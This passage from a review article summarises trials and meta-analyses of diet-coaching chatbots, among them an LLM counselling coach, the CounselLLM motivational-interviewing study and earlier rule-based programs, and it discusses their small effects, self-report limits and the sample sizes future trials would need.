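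Participants also used the coach less over time, even though they received a gift voucher for every week they completed. Between the first and last weeks, the average number of messages a person sent fell from 23 to 10 with the rule-based coach, from 24 to 10 with rewording and from 28 to 13 with counselling. The counselling group used the coach on significantly more days than the rule-based group, but the chatbot offered them counselling every Friday, which alone could explain the difference.

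### Why the features made so little difference

The researchers partly blamed the counselling itself. The replies used to train the model were safe but often generic. The model also could not see users' food diaries, so it could discuss evening snacking without knowing what someone had eaten the evening before. Some participants liked the supportive tone, but others found the advice unhelpful or felt that the attempts at comfort got in the way of a clear, quick answer. One objected to being told that snacking "can be a way to fuel your body", which sounded like encouragement to snack.

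Many people wanted meal suggestions, which the researchers had excluded for safety. The researchers believe nobody would have approved a trial of a chatbot free to answer any question. The result therefore applies to a cautious coaching chatbot with a narrow range of functions, which is quite different from using ChatGPT for meal plans.

The coach also struggled to understand typing errors, unexpected phrasing and the different ways people write dates, although the researchers had used examples to train the part that interpreted messages. About half of the counselling group and 59% of the rewording group complained about this, compared with 32% of the rule-based group. Perhaps the more fluent replies led people to expect the coach to understand them better.

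The researchers also discovered partway through the study that they had trained the counselling model on only a fraction of the suitable examples. They replaced it in time for the fifth week, and eight of the 28 people in the group noticed an improvement. The coach lost access to the food diaries for a few days in June. The researchers chose a small model so it could answer everyone within seconds, and they accept that a larger one might have done better.

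The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. With about 27 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary), which would be a large effect for dietary advice. Repeated weekly measurements raise that chance somewhat. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the rule-based coach helped.

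Participants reported their own diets by typing in their meals. Each morning the coach queried suspicious entries, such as a day with fewer than four foods or less than half the calorie goal, but this would not catch a forgotten snack. Zhang and colleagues warn that food diaries are prone to systematic errors. The comparison would still be fair if all three groups forgot the same things, but a chatbot that makes people feel watched could change what they write down without changing what they eat.

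### Intentions after ten minutes of counselling

A second study had a clearly positive result, but it measured something easier to change. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (Bak, Quan and colleagues, 2025) studied people who were ambivalent about their diet: they intended to eat better within six months but had no plans to start in the next 30 days. Counsellors often use motivational interviewing with such people, asking open questions and reflecting the answers back so that clients find their own reasons to change.

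The researchers built a chatbot called CounselLLM on the same small model, Llama 3 8B, without retraining it. Its prompt contained a description of a counsellor's role, information on counselling methods, government advice on healthy eating and 20 excerpts from real counselling sessions. They first tested five versions on 27 written scenarios. The information on counselling and healthy eating made little difference to the replies, but the excerpts made a large one. With them, the chatbot encouraged users about 1.5 times per reply, up from 0.4, to think about how a healthier diet fitted the person they wanted to be. A knowledge base of guidelines would probably not get a chatbot to counsel people this way either.

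They then recruited 26 adults. The 24 they describe had an average age of 28, and most had university degrees. Each person had two chats of about ten minutes, one with CounselLLM and one with plain Llama 3, each about a different problem, such as too much sugar or too few vegetables. The order varied between participants. Before and after each chat, participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to make a change immediately.

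This rating rose after both chats, and significantly more after CounselLLM (p < 0.001). Participants' knowledge of healthy eating did not change, nor did their views of its risks and benefits. In the last third of the conversations, CounselLLM's users made 19 statements committing to a change and none resisting it, while the plain model's users made 20 statements resisting it. One participant complained that the plain model wrote too many long paragraphs and asked too few questions.

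The comparison with plain Llama 3 is a strength, because it separates the effect of the counselling style from the effect of chatting to any chatbot about food. But the study didn't measure what participants ate. It ended after the second chat, and its main result depends on one question answered minutes after a conversation designed to raise their score. Participants knew that the study was about changing behaviour and the researchers were watching their screens, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Intentions can also fade quickly, as they did within 15 days among the parents who discussed the HPV vaccine with a chatbot.

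Both studies gave people supportive counselling from versions of the same model. In one, intentions rose after ten minutes. In the other, seven weeks of food diaries showed no clear benefit. These results don't contradict each other, because the participants and the counselling differed, but a rise in intention is weak evidence that someone's diet will change.

### Pooled trials of older chatbots

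Evidence from earlier chatbots is more encouraging. Singh, Olds and colleagues (2023) analysed 19 trials in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of chatbots on lifestyle behaviours*, which Belkhouribchia and Pen cite. People who used a chatbot ate about one more serving of fruit and vegetables a day (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7). That is a worthwhile gain, because the US guidelines set a goal of five servings a day for someone eating 2,000 calories.

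The estimate comes from only four studies with 289 people. Most of the 19 trials were about physical activity, and fruit and vegetables were the only part of the diet for which the researchers could pool results. Zhang and colleagues describe the outcome as an improvement in diet quality, which is too broad, because people can eat more fruit and vegetables without changing the rest of their diet.

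None of the 19 trials tested a chatbot like today's. Singh and colleagues ended their search on 1 September 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. Seven of the chatbots used some form of artificial intelligence or language processing, and the papers on them were published between 2013 and 2021. The trials lasted between two weeks and a year, with a median of six weeks.

Fourteen of the 19 studies were of weak quality, and five compared people before and after, with no control group. In the three randomised trials that measured fruit and vegetables, the gain was still about one serving, but the true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.15. The main paper does not state how those trials measured what people ate, but self-report is most likely because researchers usually count servings by asking people. Singh and colleagues call for better measurements and longer follow-up.

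*Interactive Conversational Agents to Improve Dietary Behaviors for Health Promotion* (Amil, Gagnon and colleagues, 2025), a newer review, found more mixed results. Although it searched for studies up to December 2024, every chatbot in the 11 papers it included was either an animated character or a rule-based program. Two studies found gains in fruit or vegetable intake and another found none. Results for protein, whole grains, sugar and salt were mostly inconsistent or not significant. At least three of the studies are also in the review by Singh and colleagues, so the two reviews are not independent.

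Two of the programs in this review failed in different ways. In a trial of an animated health adviser for African American women, 69% of users said they had used its suggestions to improve their eating, compared with 66% of women who said the same of ordinary information sheets. In later research on the same adviser, the median user logged in only six times in a year, and the progress seen at six months had shrunk by month twelve. In another study, older adults logged in about 40 times on average to a program with two animated characters. They spent most of that time filling in food diaries, and ate no more fruit or vegetables.

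The evidence for young people suggests smaller effects. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of studies in adolescents and young adults, includes six trials that measured various health behaviours. Chatbots improved these behaviours by 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 0.59 for fruit and vegetable intake in Singh and colleagues' analysis. If 0.59 corresponds to one serving a day, 0.11 would be about a fifth of a serving.

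### Newer trials and the missing one

Searches of PubMed and preprints up to early December 2026 found no trial that gave people a chatbot grounded in official dietary guidelines and then measured what they ate. CounselLLM is among the closest because its prompt drew on government advice, but no retrieval step was reported and the study measured intention rather than eating. *Digital twin–supported behavioral intention in mothers of young children* also measured only intention, using 121 self-assessment questionnaires. In the randomised trial with Korean kidney patients, both chatbots used the guidelines.

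*Efficacy of FiberMore, an AI-Based mHealth Intervention to Increase Dietary Fiber Intake* describes a small planned randomised trial that should measure what people eat. It will test a chatbot based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in people with type 2 diabetes, using a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o to estimate fibre from photographs of meals. In an earlier check, the GPT-4o model's estimates agreed with reference values better than a dietitian's did (0.79 against 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement). No trial results seem to be out yet.

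Counting people's actual choices avoids relying on self-report. *Relational Appliances* (2026) tested a robot that recommended snacks from inside a refrigerator. The 13 people who received its advice chose a healthy snack 73% of the time, compared with 56% for the eight in the control group. With so few people and such varied choices, the gap could easily be due to chance. A separate test of healthy food choices before and after the session found no significant improvement.

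There is stronger evidence for automated programmes that do more than answer questions. Zhang and colleagues summarise a trial with 368 people in which a fully automated diabetes prevention programme did as well as one with a human coach. In the automated group, 31.7% reached the main target, against 31.9% in the coached group, and more people started the automated programme (93% against 83%). In another trial, 225 adults with prediabetes followed either a Mediterranean diet or one that an algorithm had designed around their predicted blood sugar responses. After six months, a blood-test measure of average sugar levels had fallen by 0.16 percentage points with the algorithm's diet and 0.08 with the Mediterranean diet. Neither programme was a chatbot answering questions from guidelines, but the second trial shows that researchers can test dietary advice with a blood test instead of relying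 on people's memories.

The missing trial would need to be large if it compared a chatbot that uses the guidelines with one that doesn't. The difference between the groups would probably be much smaller than the effect Singh and colleagues found. If it were 0.11 standard deviations, the trial would need about 1,300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. A trial comparing a grounded chatbot with no chatbot would need about 45 people per group for the same chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Singh and colleagues found.

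A trial of dietary advice would also take time. *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education* (Huang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a related field that began in February 2024 and appeared in print in June 2026. By the time a dietary trial on that schedule was published, the developer would probably have replaced the model it tested. Researchers could reduce the problem by keeping the guidelines and instructions fixed and updating the model on planned dates, with the same update for both groups. For advice on salt, they could measure sodium in urine collected over 24 hours, which would show whether people had eaten less salt without relying on food diaries.
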